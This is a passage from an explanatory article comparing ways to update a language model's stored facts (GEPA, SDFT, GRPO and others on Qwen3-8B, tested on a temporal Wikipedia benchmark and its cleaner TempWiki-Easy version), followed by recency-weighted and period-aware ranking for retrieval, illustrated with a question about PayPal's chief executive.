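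The paper compares eight ways of updating Qwen3-8B, and several seemed to damage the model's knowledge of facts that hadn't changed. GEPA, which rewrites the model's prompt, had the highest score on changed facts in the last comparison, at 0.24, but the score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT, which trains a model on new examples while keeping it close to its previous version, lowered the score on unchanged facts from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO did best among the methods that change the model's weights, raising the score on changed facts by an average of 1.6 points without a matching loss on unchanged facts.

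Much of this damage disappeared in TempWiki-Easy, the paper's cleaner version of the test. Many differences between two copies of Wikipedia don't reflect changes in the world, because editors also reformat names and reorder lists. In one question from the original test, the stored answer for São Paulo's twin city is Buenos Aires, though a city can have many twins. TempWiki-Easy keeps only kinds of fact that can clearly change, uses a language model to remove cosmetic edits, and gives credit for partly correct answers.

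On TempWiki-Easy, SDFT no longer harmed the unchanged facts, but it didn't learn the changed ones. GRPO and a related method, SDPO, scored about 0.22 on the changed facts in the last comparison, compared with 0.17 for the original model without any update. So the apparent conflict between learning new facts and keeping old ones came largely from the test. The remaining gains are small, and uncertain because there were only 50 questions per group.

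The paper also lists the 50 changed facts in each test separately from the 500 used for training. If the two sets don't overlap, one would expect small gains, because learning that one company has a new boss would hardly help the model name another company's.

These changes are real and recent, but the model answers from memory and doesn't search. Each update took less than an hour on eight H100 graphics processors, so computing time is not a major obstacle for a model of this size. Updating the model's memory would make Recall work until the facts change again, such as when another chief executive leaves.

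### Updating what the agent searches

Developers can instead refresh the documents and leave the model alone. The new pages then sit beside the old ones, and the search tool has to decide which to show first. *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* (2025) describes a score that combines how well a page matches the question with how recent it is:

score = 0.7 × similarity + 0.3 × 0.5^(age in days / 14)

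The second term halves every 14 days. The paper applies the score to every document instead of just the closest matches, because the newest relevant page often isn't among them.

This may suit breaking news, but it would not help with the PayPal question. On 8 August 2026 the announcement about Lores is 186 days old, and its bonus for being recent is only about 0.00003. A profile of Chriss from June 2024 gets practically no bonus either, so whichever document matches the question better ranks first. With a half-life of almost five years, which fits the average tenure of a chief executive, the announcement's bonus would be about 0.06 larger than the profile's. That could put the announcement first if both matched the question about equally well, but a profile that matched the wording of the question better would still easily outrank it.

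A preference for recent pages is also wrong for questions about the past. *RAG or Learning?* (2026) instead compares each item's date with the period the question is about. Items dated within that period get the full score for time, and the score falls exponentially with an item's distance from it. For a question about June 2024, the old profile of Chriss would then correctly rank above the announcement about Lores. The tool still needs to know which period the question is about, so for "Who is PayPal's CEO?" somebody has to give it today's date.
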